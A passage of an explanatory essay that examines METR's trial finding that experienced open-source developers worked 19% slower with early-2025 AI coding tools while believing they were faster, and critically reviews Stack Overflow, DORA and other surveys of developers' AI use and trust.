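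Some people and tasks never entered the trial, and this is the hardest problem to rule out. Developers who relied heavily on AI had a reason to stay away, because they would have to work without it on about half of their tasks. No one told Becker and colleagues this during recruitment, but one participant said afterward that it would probably keep them from joining another such study. The tasks were also shorter than usual, because developers were asked to break up long ones. "It was the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end," one developer said.

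One participant has since written about holding tasks back from the study. Some felt too important or too daunting to risk having to do without AI. Others were large, open-ended and hard to describe neatly enough, even though AI might have helped more with them. If many participants did the same, the +19% is too high for their work as a whole. Nobody measured how common this was in early 2025, and it later became serious enough to spoil METR's second experiment.

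### Practice with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought this suggested that the study had mainly measured a learning curve. He argued that getting a real boost from AI tools takes more practice than most people think, and that developers fitting a new tool into their work will be slower until they have mastered it.

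Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, answered him online, and Willison published the reply. More than 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience with prompting language models. Before the results were known, prompting was the only skill most outside reviewers had worried about, and people generally considered Cursor easy to pick up for anyone who knew VSCode, the editor it is based on. The experts who made forecasts also knew how experienced the developers were. METR had given them early figures in which only 25% of the developers had used Cursor. This should have made the experts more cautious, but they still expected a large gain.

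Rush added that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than these developers. The freelancers in the web server experiment, for example, had only a one-minute video to learn from. But they used Copilot's autocomplete, which takes much less skill than directing Cursor's agent through a million lines of code, so a learning curve could still matter for the agent.

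The trial's data give little support to the idea that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. One participant later wrote that the agent wasn't hard to learn and that the short training had been enough.

There seemed to be one exception. The first version of the paper reported that the only developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor had been roughly 25% faster with AI. Willison quoted this passage, which fits his theory well. But after publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected their survey answer and told the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. In a footnote to the revised paper, Becker and colleagues report that adding this developer's tasks moves the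 estimate for the most practiced group from about −25% to about zero. They left the original chart unchanged, so it still shows the speedup.

The two very practiced users therefore had opposite results, which don't support a conclusion either way. Rush accepts that people may pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, and that the study provides little evidence about those skills. He also describes a problem that a longer study wouldn't remove. People who use AI a great deal may get worse at programming without it. Their measured speedup would then grow even if they had become no better at using AI, because they would be slower on the tasks they did without it.

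Willison agreed with Rush that it was shallow to pick out a single factor, but he still singled out how well the developers already knew their projects. Becker and colleagues also think this familiarity contributed to the slowdown, along with several other causes.

### What the authors said the result does not show

METR expected people to share the main chart without the paper. This had happened with its earlier research on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and many people thought a claim about automatically scorable software tasks applied to all tasks. So its staff put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of participants in the chart's title and subtitle, as METR explained a month after publication. The paper also has a table of claims that its evidence does not support.

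The trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their participants or projects are typical of software work, and they consider the result compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They studied only software work, so the result has no bearing on whether AI helps lawyers or scientists. It also doesn't mean that AI slowed the 16 participants on everything they did, since some of them seem to have been faster with it.

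They also leave open whether the same developers could have done better with the models of the time. Cursor normally had a model produce only a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per request. A system that made many attempts at once and picked the best might have been more reliable, and a model trained further on the particular project might have been too. The developers might also have done better with much more practice.

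The trial's last limitation is its date. In its progress report for that summer, METR called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities". Becker and colleagues thought more reliable or faster systems could reverse the result, even for experts working on large projects they knew well. They had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to issues from some of the same projects, though not code that was ready to merge. They wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, a significant speedup might soon follow in this setting.

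## Why the work took longer and why the developers did not notice

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, using screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found support for five and evidence against six, and the other nine remained unclear. They call these findings speculative because the subgroups are small and, among 20 reasons, a few could seem supported by chance.

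### Five likely causes of the slowdown

The rules of the trial allowed AI without requiring it, so developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down should have stopped using it. The measured change should then have been no worse than about 0%. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers used AI too much because they were too optimistic about it. Their evidence is the developers' mistaken estimates, which show optimism but don't show that it led anyone to use AI more. Developers may also have kept using AI out of curiosity, or because the study was about AI. If overoptimism did lead to overuse, the misjudgment caused part of the slowdown.

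The effect of AI also depends on how quickly a developer could do the task alone. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with AI, whoever does it. A newcomer who would need two hours alone saves half the time, while a maintainer who would need 50 minutes takes 20% longer. The participants knew their projects well, so most were closer to the maintainer. For the later half of the tasks, they rated beforehand how much experience they had with that type of task and how much they would have to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that familiarity contributed.

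Developers' comments also suggest that AI helps more when they know less about the task or the code. One was working with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as saving a change) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of code, and it found a helper function the developer hadn't known about. But a developer who imagined being the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

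The AI probably performed worse because the projects were large and old. One developer tried to use it for a large restructuring and found that it "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another asked for changes to a long file, and the AI began editing unrelated parts of it. The evidence for this is mostly such comments. Becker and colleagues also point to earlier experiments that found gains on small new programs, but those experiments differed in many other ways.

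The AI's output was often unusable. The 13 developers whose Cursor usage data METR could collect accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Even when developers rejected a suggestion, they had spent time writing the prompt and reading the result, and sometimes testing it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand. Accepted code also needed checking and editing. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and all of them said they modified it.

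The AI made some of its errors because it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. A developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it, while the AI might remove it to tidy the code. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor to the project and put its changes in the wrong places. A participant later wrote that Cursor's agent couldn't pick up the project's conventions for writing tests, even with many examples in neighboring folders. It left out the link to the bug each test was for, and it invented new things to test instead of reproducing what the user had reported.

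The data can't show how much each cause contributed, because nearly everyone in the trial had maintained a large project for years. Someone with that experience works fast without AI, knows a great deal that isn't written down and probably has strict standards for new code. Unreliable output is the cause most likely to have weakened since, because it was specific to the models of early 2025.

### What the screen recordings show

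To find out where the time went, METR had people watch 128 screen recordings, totaling 143 hours, and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues then removed recordings that were broken, showed cheating, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had logged. That left 74 recordings, including 44 of tasks where AI was allowed.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. One developer said that larger restructurings took the AI a couple of minutes, and another went on Twitter while waiting. But one said they never waited more than about 20 seconds.

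If these shares hold for the 100-minute task that took 119 minutes with AI, reviewing and cleaning took about 11 minutes and waiting about five. Together they account for only about 16 of the 19 extra minutes, even if AI saved no time on writing code. Prompting, idling or a more roundabout way of working must account for the rest. The shares are rough because the labelers started with the shorter recordings and never got to many of the longer ones.

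### The developers had logged the times themselves

The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, even though the slowdown was measured from time logs they had kept themselves.

The slowdown wasn't obvious from the logged times because each developer completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths. To see the effect of AI, a developer would have had to compare the logged times with the forecasts, separately for tasks with and without AI, and nobody asked them to do this.

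Even with a perfect calculation, one developer could not have told from their own tasks whether AI was slowing them down. On the logarithmic scale that the trial used, the standard error of the overall result is about 0.08. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so for 15 tasks instead of 246 it would be about four times as large, or 0.32. A developer with an average result would have had a 95% interval for the change in completion time of roughly −35% to +120%. That range includes both the measured +19% and the −20% that the developers believed in.

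Individual developers' mistakes are understandable, but it is harder to explain why their errors didn't cancel out. If all 16 had done the calculation, their answers would have varied widely but averaged close to the trial's own result. Instead, their average estimate was 39 points too favorable to AI, so something must have pushed many of the estimates in the same direction. There are several possible causes, none of which the trial tested directly.

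### The missing comparison and the good memories

Developers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could blame a long task on the task itself. The participant whose half-hour speed fix took more than four hours also spent four hours and 20 minutes on a batch of tests, instead of one hour. AI was allowed on both tasks. The participant later wondered whether the tasks might have taken even longer without it, which no one can disprove for a single task.

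The missing comparison makes errors possible, but it doesn't explain why the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them. The freelancers in the 2022 web server experiment had no comparison either, and they underestimated how much Copilot had helped. Without a comparison, people probably rely on what they already believe about the tool, and the developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time.

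Memorable successes could have had a similar effect. Suppose a developer uses AI on eight tasks that take two hours each and, like the developer with the Git hooks, believes that it saved them three hours on one of them. If they think AI made no difference to the other seven, they will estimate that the 16 hours of work would have taken 19 without it. Their memory of one task would then lead them to estimate an overall saving of 16%, close to the average that the developers reported.

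The losses are easier to forget if they come in small pieces, such as five minutes spent correcting style or rewriting a prompt. Some indirect evidence for this comes from Copilot's early users, whose feeling of productivity depended more on how often they accepted suggestions than on whether the accepted code stayed in the program. But METR's developers also remembered some large losses, such as the wasted hour, and nobody has checked whether they gave these less weight than the successes.

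After the results came out, one participant reread the reports they had written on each task and noticed how much time had gone into missteps with AI. The slowdown then seemed less surprising to them, though AI had felt like a speedup at the time. This fits the idea that people remember AI's successes better than its missteps. But the developer already knew that AI had slowed people down, which would have made the missteps more noticeable.

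### Effort and felt time

Perhaps working with AI was easier, and developers mistook less effort for less time. When METR asked about effort, the answers were mixed. One developer said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", another said they hadn't really thought about some of the problems, and another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues list ease among the factors with an unclear effect. Developers also rated the effort of every task from 1 to 5, and those ratings would allow a better test. If the explanation is right, the developers who found AI tasks easiest for their length should have overestimated their time savings the most.

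*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the software company SAP that measured both effort and time. Its 22 developers worked on short set tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing tests, with and without Copilot. They were faster and felt less burdened when they used only autocomplete or only the chat, but both benefits disappeared when they combined the two on one task. Tasks that felt harder also tended to take longer, so effort was a fair guide to time in these sessions.

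During three days of ordinary work, the same developers rated development tasks with AI as more mentally demanding than those without it (4.72 against 4.14). The difference in how productive they felt was small enough to be due to chance (3.93 against 3.72). These ratings don't support the idea that AI generally makes everyday programming feel effortless. They also don't show that AI made the work harder, because developers chose when to use it and may have saved it for difficult tasks.

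The developers' general opinions of AI were more favorable than these ratings. Before the study, they mostly agreed that AI made them more productive (an average of 4.32 out of 5) and their work less strenuous (4.05). The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may give AI more credit when asked about it in general than when rating individual tasks. The −20% estimate in METR's study also came from a general question, asked once at the end.

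#### The keyboard and the mouse

Bruce Tognazzini, who worked on the Macintosh interface at Apple, argued that demanding work makes time seem to pass faster, which conflicts with the idea that an easier task feels shorter. In a passage that Gruber (2007) quotes, he claimed that people in Apple's tests consistently said the keyboard was faster than the mouse, while stopwatch timings consistently showed that the mouse was faster. In *Keyboard vs. The Mouse, pt 1*, Tognazzini (1989) said that users take about two seconds to decide which special key to press, but the decision absorbs them so completely that they don't notice the time. He said that reaching for the mouse also takes about two seconds, but is boring, so users do notice the time.

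He later described one test in a magazine column signed Tog (1992). He typed a paragraph in Microsoft Word and replaced every letter "e" with a vertical bar. The test subjects then had to change the bars back. They took an average of 99.43 seconds moving through the text with the cursor keys and 50.22 seconds with the mouse. All of them said the cursor keys had been much faster.

This closely resembles METR's result, since people were sure that the method that took twice as long was the faster one, but the evidence is weak. The column doesn't give the number of subjects or how practiced they were. Dan Luu, quoted in *Is the Keyboard Faster Than the Mouse?* (2017), objects that nobody can reproduce the broader 1989 claim because Tognazzini never described the experiments behind it. *keyboard shortcuts are faster is myth* (2007) reports a blogger's repeat of the test with a 94-word text, in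 which the cursor keys took 93 seconds and the mouse 239. One person's attempt doesn't refute the original averages, but it suggests that which method is faster depends a lot on the user. It is also a poor test of the more interesting claim, that people can misjudge which method was faster, because the blogger already preferred the keys.

If Tognazzini is right about felt time, less effort should have made the AI tasks seem longer. Both ideas could be true if working with AI is absorbing but not strenuous. The participant who spent more than four hours on the batch of tests described something like this. Getting the agent to do all the work with as little help as possible became a kind of game, and it was more fun than writing dozens of similar tests by hand. But this developer enjoyed using the agent without thinking it had been faster.

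A reader's letter printed with Tognazzini's 1989 column suggests a different reason why AI might feel fast. Nolan Larsen of the software company WordPerfect had designed a small text editor that redrew its window line by line whenever the user scrolled sideways, and users complained that it was slow. The developers changed it to shift the existing text first and then redraw every line as before. This took longer overall, but users thought it was much faster, presumably because something useful happened at once. A coding assistant similarly produces a lot of plausible code within seconds, and the corrections come later. METR's trial did not test whether this early progress affected the developers' estimates.

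### Waiting, and an estimate given weeks later

Developers may have left the time they spent waiting for the AI out of their estimates, especially if they read something else while it worked. Their logs did include this time, and agreed closely with the length of the recordings. In the recordings, developers spent 4% of their time waiting and 9% reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Forgetting the waiting would have made the 119-minute task feel like 114 minutes, and forgetting both would have made it feel like about 104, still well above the 80 minutes they believed it had taken.

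Time that developers spent waiting for the AI but didn't count therefore explains little, if any, of the perception gap, at least with the tools of early 2025. Some of their idle time may also have been spent waiting for the AI, but developers had idle time without AI too.

How METR asked for the estimate may have mattered more. After each task, developers logged their minutes and effort, but not how much they thought AI had helped. They gave a single figure for the whole trial in the exit survey, in some cases weeks after their last task. By then, they may have remembered what they had expected better than what had happened. The exit interview could have strengthened this effect, because its outline had the interviewer first ask what effect developers had expected AI to have before the study, then how much they believed it had changed their time. According to the survey form, the survey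 was the last step of the study, so many developers had probably talked about their expectations shortly before they filled it in.

Anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates toward it, would explain why the developers' average belief moved only from −24% to −20%. But the belief would also have stayed nearly the same if the developers had forgotten their forecasts and still thought that AI makes programmers faster. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask all developers for an estimate afterwards but only some for a forecast beforehand. They could also ask for the estimate right after each task.

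### Judging one's own work after AI help

Another experiment found that people's expectations barely changed after they used AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once for each problem. They estimated their scores before starting and again after finishing, without being told which answers were right.

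| | Before | After | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Own score without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (other people) |
| Score of the AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points, and slightly more after the test than before it. They also thought AI had raised their score by 4.9 points, while the measured difference was 3.5. That difference is uncertain because the figure without AI comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who may have been better or worse at such problems. But unlike METR's developers, the participants were right that AI had helped.

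Participants' estimates of ChatGPT's score on its own suggest where the error came from. They thought it would get almost 18 of the 20 problems right, but it averaged under 14. Someone who trusts ChatGPT that much and mostly accepts its answers will expect to score 16 or 17, basing that estimate more on the tool's reputation than on their own work. The developers in METR's trial may have judged their speed in a similar way, since they had heard for years that AI makes programmers faster.

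Participants with a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was only 0.21. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones (77 versus 82 out of 100).

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment, with 452 people, that added a group working without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. The AI group again scored higher and again overestimated its scores. The bonus makes it unlikely that participants were careless. Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated themselves the most, as usually happens on such tests, but with AI the error was similar for everyone. Most participants just copied the question into the chat and accepted the answer.

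*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a reason for this kind of error. Getting stuck is a sign that people may be wrong and should check their work, and AI's instant, fluent answers remove that sign. The explanation fits logic problems better than programming, where failing tests clearly show that something is wrong. METR's developers checked the AI's code carefully but misjudged how long the work took, which tests don't measure.

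AI help does not always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted how many questions they would get right on a final test. On average, every group underestimated its scores, by 0.93 points without AI and by 0.53 with ordinary AI help. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. AI's effect on self-assessment therefore seems to depend on the task and on what people have to judge, and nobody in these experiments had to judge time.

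### Satisfied users and small savings

A survey at the bank BNY Mellon suggests that developers do not simply confuse liking a tool with being faster. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers about Copilot from 2,898 engineers there. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but about 60% said that it saved them less than an hour a week.

An hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. If the engineers spent about 29% of their time writing code, as the SAP developers estimated for themselves, an hour would be about 9% of their coding time. That is far below the 20% that METR's developers believed AI had saved them, so developers don't always report large time savings from AI when asked.

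The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. Most engineers evidently didn't treat the two questions as the same, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a pleasant tool feels fast.

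The survey can't show whether the reported savings were real. Its possible answers ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week", so an engineer who knew that Copilot made them 19% slower could only have answered "No time savings". Engineers could also skip the questions, so people with little interest in Copilot may be missing from the results.

Chen and colleagues also interviewed 11 of the bank's developers about what else mattered to them. Some valued not having to interrupt a colleague or search the web for an answer, and one said they no longer visited Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Developers also talked about frustration, how easily colleagues could review the code, whether they were still learning, and whether the work felt like their own. A tool can help with some of these things without making developers faster.

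### Easier work as a benefit in itself

One reply to METR's result is that developers may have good reasons to use AI even when it slows them down. If it makes the work less tiring or more enjoyable, they may not mind taking longer, as people often accept slower work for the sake of comfort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers got something valuable from it, and doubt that they continued only because they misjudged their speed.

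This is plausible, but the 69% is weak evidence for it. These developers still believed AI saved them a fifth of their time, which would have been reason enough to continue. A better test would be to tell developers their measured results and see how many keep using the tool.

Easier work could also raise daily output by letting developers concentrate for longer. Suppose a developer can concentrate for six hours a day without AI. With tasks taking 19% longer, they would need just over seven hours to finish the same amount. If AI made the work less tiring and they could concentrate for eight hours, they would get more done each day despite being slower on every task. Nobody measured whether this happened, and the SAP developers reported a higher mental load with AI, which is a reason to doubt it.

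In his 1992 column, Tognazzini had some sympathy for the same reply, that a delay doesn't matter if people don't experience it, and he had campaigned for cursor keys on the Macintosh himself. But he insisted that someone who takes twice as long can't be more productive. Whether it matters more how the work feels or how long it takes depends on its purpose. A volunteer who maintains a project on weekends may reasonably prefer an enjoyable afternoon to a quick one. A company that plans its staffing around an imagined 20% saving will miss its deadlines.

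People can only make a sensible trade if they know what they are giving up. WordPerfect's developers knew that their scrolling method was slower, but they kept it because users were happier with it. The developers in METR's study thought that AI was saving them time, so they had no reason to ask whether the easier work was worth the extra minutes.

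## Surveys of AI use and trust, 2023 to 2026

Developers' use of AI has undoubtedly risen, but it is much less certain that their trust in it has fallen. Surveys of tens of thousands of developers are often summarized as showing that developers use AI more every year but trust it less. The usual source for this claim is Stack Overflow's annual survey, but the company changed who answered its trust question and then, in 2026, changed the question itself.

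Stack Overflow has asked about AI since 2023. The figures below come from its *Hype or not?* (2023), a press release (2023), the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), and its results pages (2025, 2026).

| Year | Use AI tools now | Favorable view of them | Trust the accuracy of their output | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | Total not stated |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% |
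| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | Question changed | Question changed |

News reports often give 84% as the share of developers using AI in 2025, but that includes people who only planned to start. The 79% figure also overstates regular use, since it includes the 14% of respondents who used AI monthly or less. About 47% used it every day.

No 2026 figure continues the first column, because Stack Overflow changed its question. It now asks about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and has respondents tick the kinds they use, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Stack Overflow writes that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That figure seems to describe only daily users, because Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a matching breakdown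 of hours and attributes part of it to daily users.

Two smaller surveys from 2026 strongly suggest that use kept growing. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 58% of almost 900 respondents used AI at work every day in February. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used AI agents in April, up from 31% in the 2025 survey.

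### Who answered the trust question

Between 2024 and 2025, trust fell by ten percentage points and distrust rose by 15, but different groups appear to have answered the trust question in the two years. In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI, and 37,302 answered the question about trust, almost exactly the number of current users (61.8% of 60,907 is about 37,600). In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so non-users must have answered the trust question too. The 2023 figures cover another group, people who used AI tools or planned to, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023).

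People who don't use AI tools probably trust them less than users do, so including them lowers the average even if nobody has changed their mind. Stack Overflow reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025, which allows a rough estimate of trust among users alone. Out of every 100 respondents, 47 used AI daily and 18 weekly, and about 28 of these 65 trusted it. Another 14 used it less often, and at most four or five of them could have trusted it, since only about 33 of all 100 respondents did. This means 28 to 33 of the 79 users trusted AI, or between 36% and 42%. Trust among current users therefore fell by between one and seven points, compared with the ten-point fall in the table.

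The rise in distrust is harder to measure because the 2025 figure includes non-users, who made up about 22% of respondents. If all of them distrusted AI, then about 31% of users did, about the same as in 2024. If two thirds of the non-users did, the share among users was 40%. Distrust among users seems likely to have risen, since a quarter of the non-users planned to start using AI soon and presumably didn't all distrust it.

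The drop in favorable views, from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, has the same problem. Judging by the 45,873 responses, Stack Overflow asked only people who used AI or planned to in 2024. In 2025, it also asked the 16% who had no such plans. If none of that 16% viewed AI favorably, 71% of the others did, and the change in who answered could explain nearly all of the drop. If some of them did view it favorably, the drop among the others was larger. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so anyone could calculate the exact figure.

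The share of users who trust AI can fall without anyone becoming more skeptical, because enthusiasts tend to start using it first. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI and 26 of those 60, or 43%, trust it. A year later another 20 start using it, perhaps because their employer wants them to, and four of them trust it. Now 30 of 80 users, or 38%, trust AI, though none of the original 60 changed their minds.

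In its retrospective, Stack Overflow gives a different caveat, that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. This appears to be a mistake, because the 2024 survey already let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and 26.6% did.

### Why 2025 has three trust figures

The 33% in the table combines the 3.1% of respondents who highly trusted the accuracy of AI output with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. However, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the article that announced the results, reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both the 29% and the 33% without explaining the difference.

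The announcement most likely counted only people who somewhat trusted AI and dropped the decimals. That answer got 40.3% in 2024, which matches the announcement's figure for that year. Leaving out the few people with high trust makes little difference to the trend, since the fall is about 11 points without them and ten with them.

The third figure appeared in October 2026, when Stack Overflow wrote that trust had been 31% "last year". No 2025 result for all respondents equals 31%, but two other published numbers do. One is the share of developers with at least ten years of experience who trusted AI (2.5% highly and 28.6% somewhat). The other is the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024, which Stack Overflow rounded up to 31% at the time and used for comparison in a press release headlined "Trust in AI at an All Time Low" (Stack Overflow, 2025). Someone may have copied the wrong number, but Stack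 Overflow has not said where the 31% came from.

### The new question of 2026

Stack Overflow compared that 31% with a new figure of more than 87% and called the difference "a huge increase", but the two figures come from different questions. Until 2025, respondents rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, the question no longer mentioned accuracy, and respondents chose the circumstances in which they would trust the output.

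| Answer chosen in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who don't trust AI for most tasks and those who are unsure or don't use it. A developer who finds that AI is often wrong, and therefore tests all its code, might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the same developer would naturally answer that they trust the output when it is easy to verify, which counts toward the 87%, even if their opinion and habits had not changed.

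On a stricter reading, only 23% trust AI for many tasks even if they can't easily check it, and only 7% extend that trust to important decisions. None of these shares is comparable with the 33% from 2025, so the published results don't show whether trust rose or fell in between.

The mix of respondents also seems to have changed again. Only 74 people said they were unsure or didn't use AI tools, while more than a fifth of those surveyed in 2025 were non-users. The question about favorable views got almost the same number of responses (14,428), so the 62% may also come mostly from users. If so, the small rise from 60% in 2025 could hide a decline. Stack Overflow does report a higher share, 71%, among people who use AI every day.

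### Google's DORA surveys

By contrast, surveys by DORA, a Google Cloud research program that has studied software teams for more than a decade, found that distrust of AI-generated code fell. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* by DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Over 80% said that AI had increased their productivity, and 30% had little or no trust in AI-generated code, down from 39% in 2024.

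DORA changed how it measured some results that year. Nathen Harvey, who leads the program, told TechTarget that it now expressed the effects of greater AI use in standard deviations from the mean. A standard deviation describes how widely answers are spread, so these effects show whether teams that use more AI do better than others, but can't be converted into minutes saved. The change affects comparisons of AI's estimated benefits between the two reports, but not comparisons of simple shares of respondents, such as the 39% and the 30%. Those shares are comparable as long as the trust question and the mix of respondents stayed the same.

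The contrast with Stack Overflow's rising distrust is smaller than it looks. "Little trust" is a milder answer than "somewhat distrust". Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, also describes AI use as nearly universal among DORA's respondents, so DORA's results include few non-users, who probably account for much of the distrust that Stack Overflow found in 2025.

DORA doesn't seem to have published a newer edition of its annual survey by October 2026. It published a report on the return on investment from AI in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), that report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise. Harvey's conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), which went online that autumn, still presented the 2025 findings.

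### Trusting the code and believing in the time saved

Many people rely on AI tools they don't trust. This can be reasonable, because a tool that writes unreliable code can still save time on the whole job, including the checking. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI, a developer spends 10 minutes on instructions, 30 on reading and testing the result, and 30 on repairs. The task takes 70 minutes, so the developer has good reason to keep using the tool and also to distrust its code. If checking and repairs take 55 minutes each, a developer with the same distrust loses 20 minutes by using AI.

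If more than 80% of DORA's respondents report higher productivity and 30% have little or no trust in AI-generated code, at least 10% must report both, because the two shares add up to more than 110%.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 70% of those who rated the effects of agents on their work agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on particular tasks, but only 38% agreed that the quality of their code had improved. In a wider group of respondents, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide.

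Distrust of AI adds work when it leads developers to check its answers. In the February 2026 survey, only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone when learning something, and 58% used it together with technical documentation. Stack Overflow calls the extra work an "AI tax". In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. The announcement of those results mistakenly attributed the extra time to the 66%. The 45% who reported this problem may still have saved time overall.

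Many developers in METR's trial were suitably wary of AI-generated code but quite wrong about how AI affected their speed. A fall in trust, even if real, therefore wouldn't mean that developers had become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

Stack Overflow also overstates its evidence that developers believe AI makes them more productive. It reported on its 2025 results page that 52% of developers agreed that AI had a positive effect on their productivity, but the survey question was whether AI had changed how they did their development work. A developer who now spends hours correcting an agent could truthfully answer "to a great extent" without feeling more productive.

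In the survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. People who trust AI may use it more, or practice may teach them which tasks it does well. Daily users may also work on code that suits it. Each person answered only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show that frequent users are better judges of their own speed.

#### Ten hours a week

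Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can also change a lot from one year to the next. In the 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

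Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week. The actual savings are unlikely to have shrunk so much in a year when the tools improved. Different people may have answered, or the novelty may have worn off. Developers may also have lost their basis for comparison, since someone who has coded with AI every day for a year has only a faint idea of how long the same work would take by hand. Most of the engineers surveyed at BNY Mellon reported far smaller savings, so results also vary greatly with the company, the tool and the answer choices.

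The share of people who report higher productivity, such as DORA's 80%, doesn't show how large they think the gain is. Atlassian asked respondents for the gain in hours, and in 2026 METR asked technical workers to estimate its size.

### Who takes part

Surveys of this size have little sampling error. Of the 33,244 people who answered the question in 2025, 33% trusted AI, with a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point. Selection bias is a much bigger concern, because Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, and anyone can take part. In 2025, a quarter of respondents visited the site daily or almost daily, and 20% lived in the United States (Stack Overflow, 2025).

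Stack Overflow's survey may underrepresent heavy AI users, because developers who ask an agent everything have less reason to visit the site and are less likely to see the invitation. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, and these were people who still visited often enough, or read the emails, to take the survey. Participation fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,000 in 2024, 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. If the heaviest AI users left first, the remaining respondents would look less trusting of AI even if developers as a whole were not.

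The sample may have shifted in other ways. The share of respondents working in one-person organizations rose from about 4% in 2025 to more than 10% in 2026. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping people go into business alone, but a jump this large in one year could also mean that a different set of people answered.

Both organizations also have a commercial interest in how developers view AI. Google offers AI coding tools, and Stack Overflow markets human-verified knowledge to companies that use AI. Their published percentages are still useful, but their descriptions of those figures deserve more caution, particularly claims of a collapse in trust one year and a huge increase the next.

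## The second METR experiment and the developers who would not work without AI

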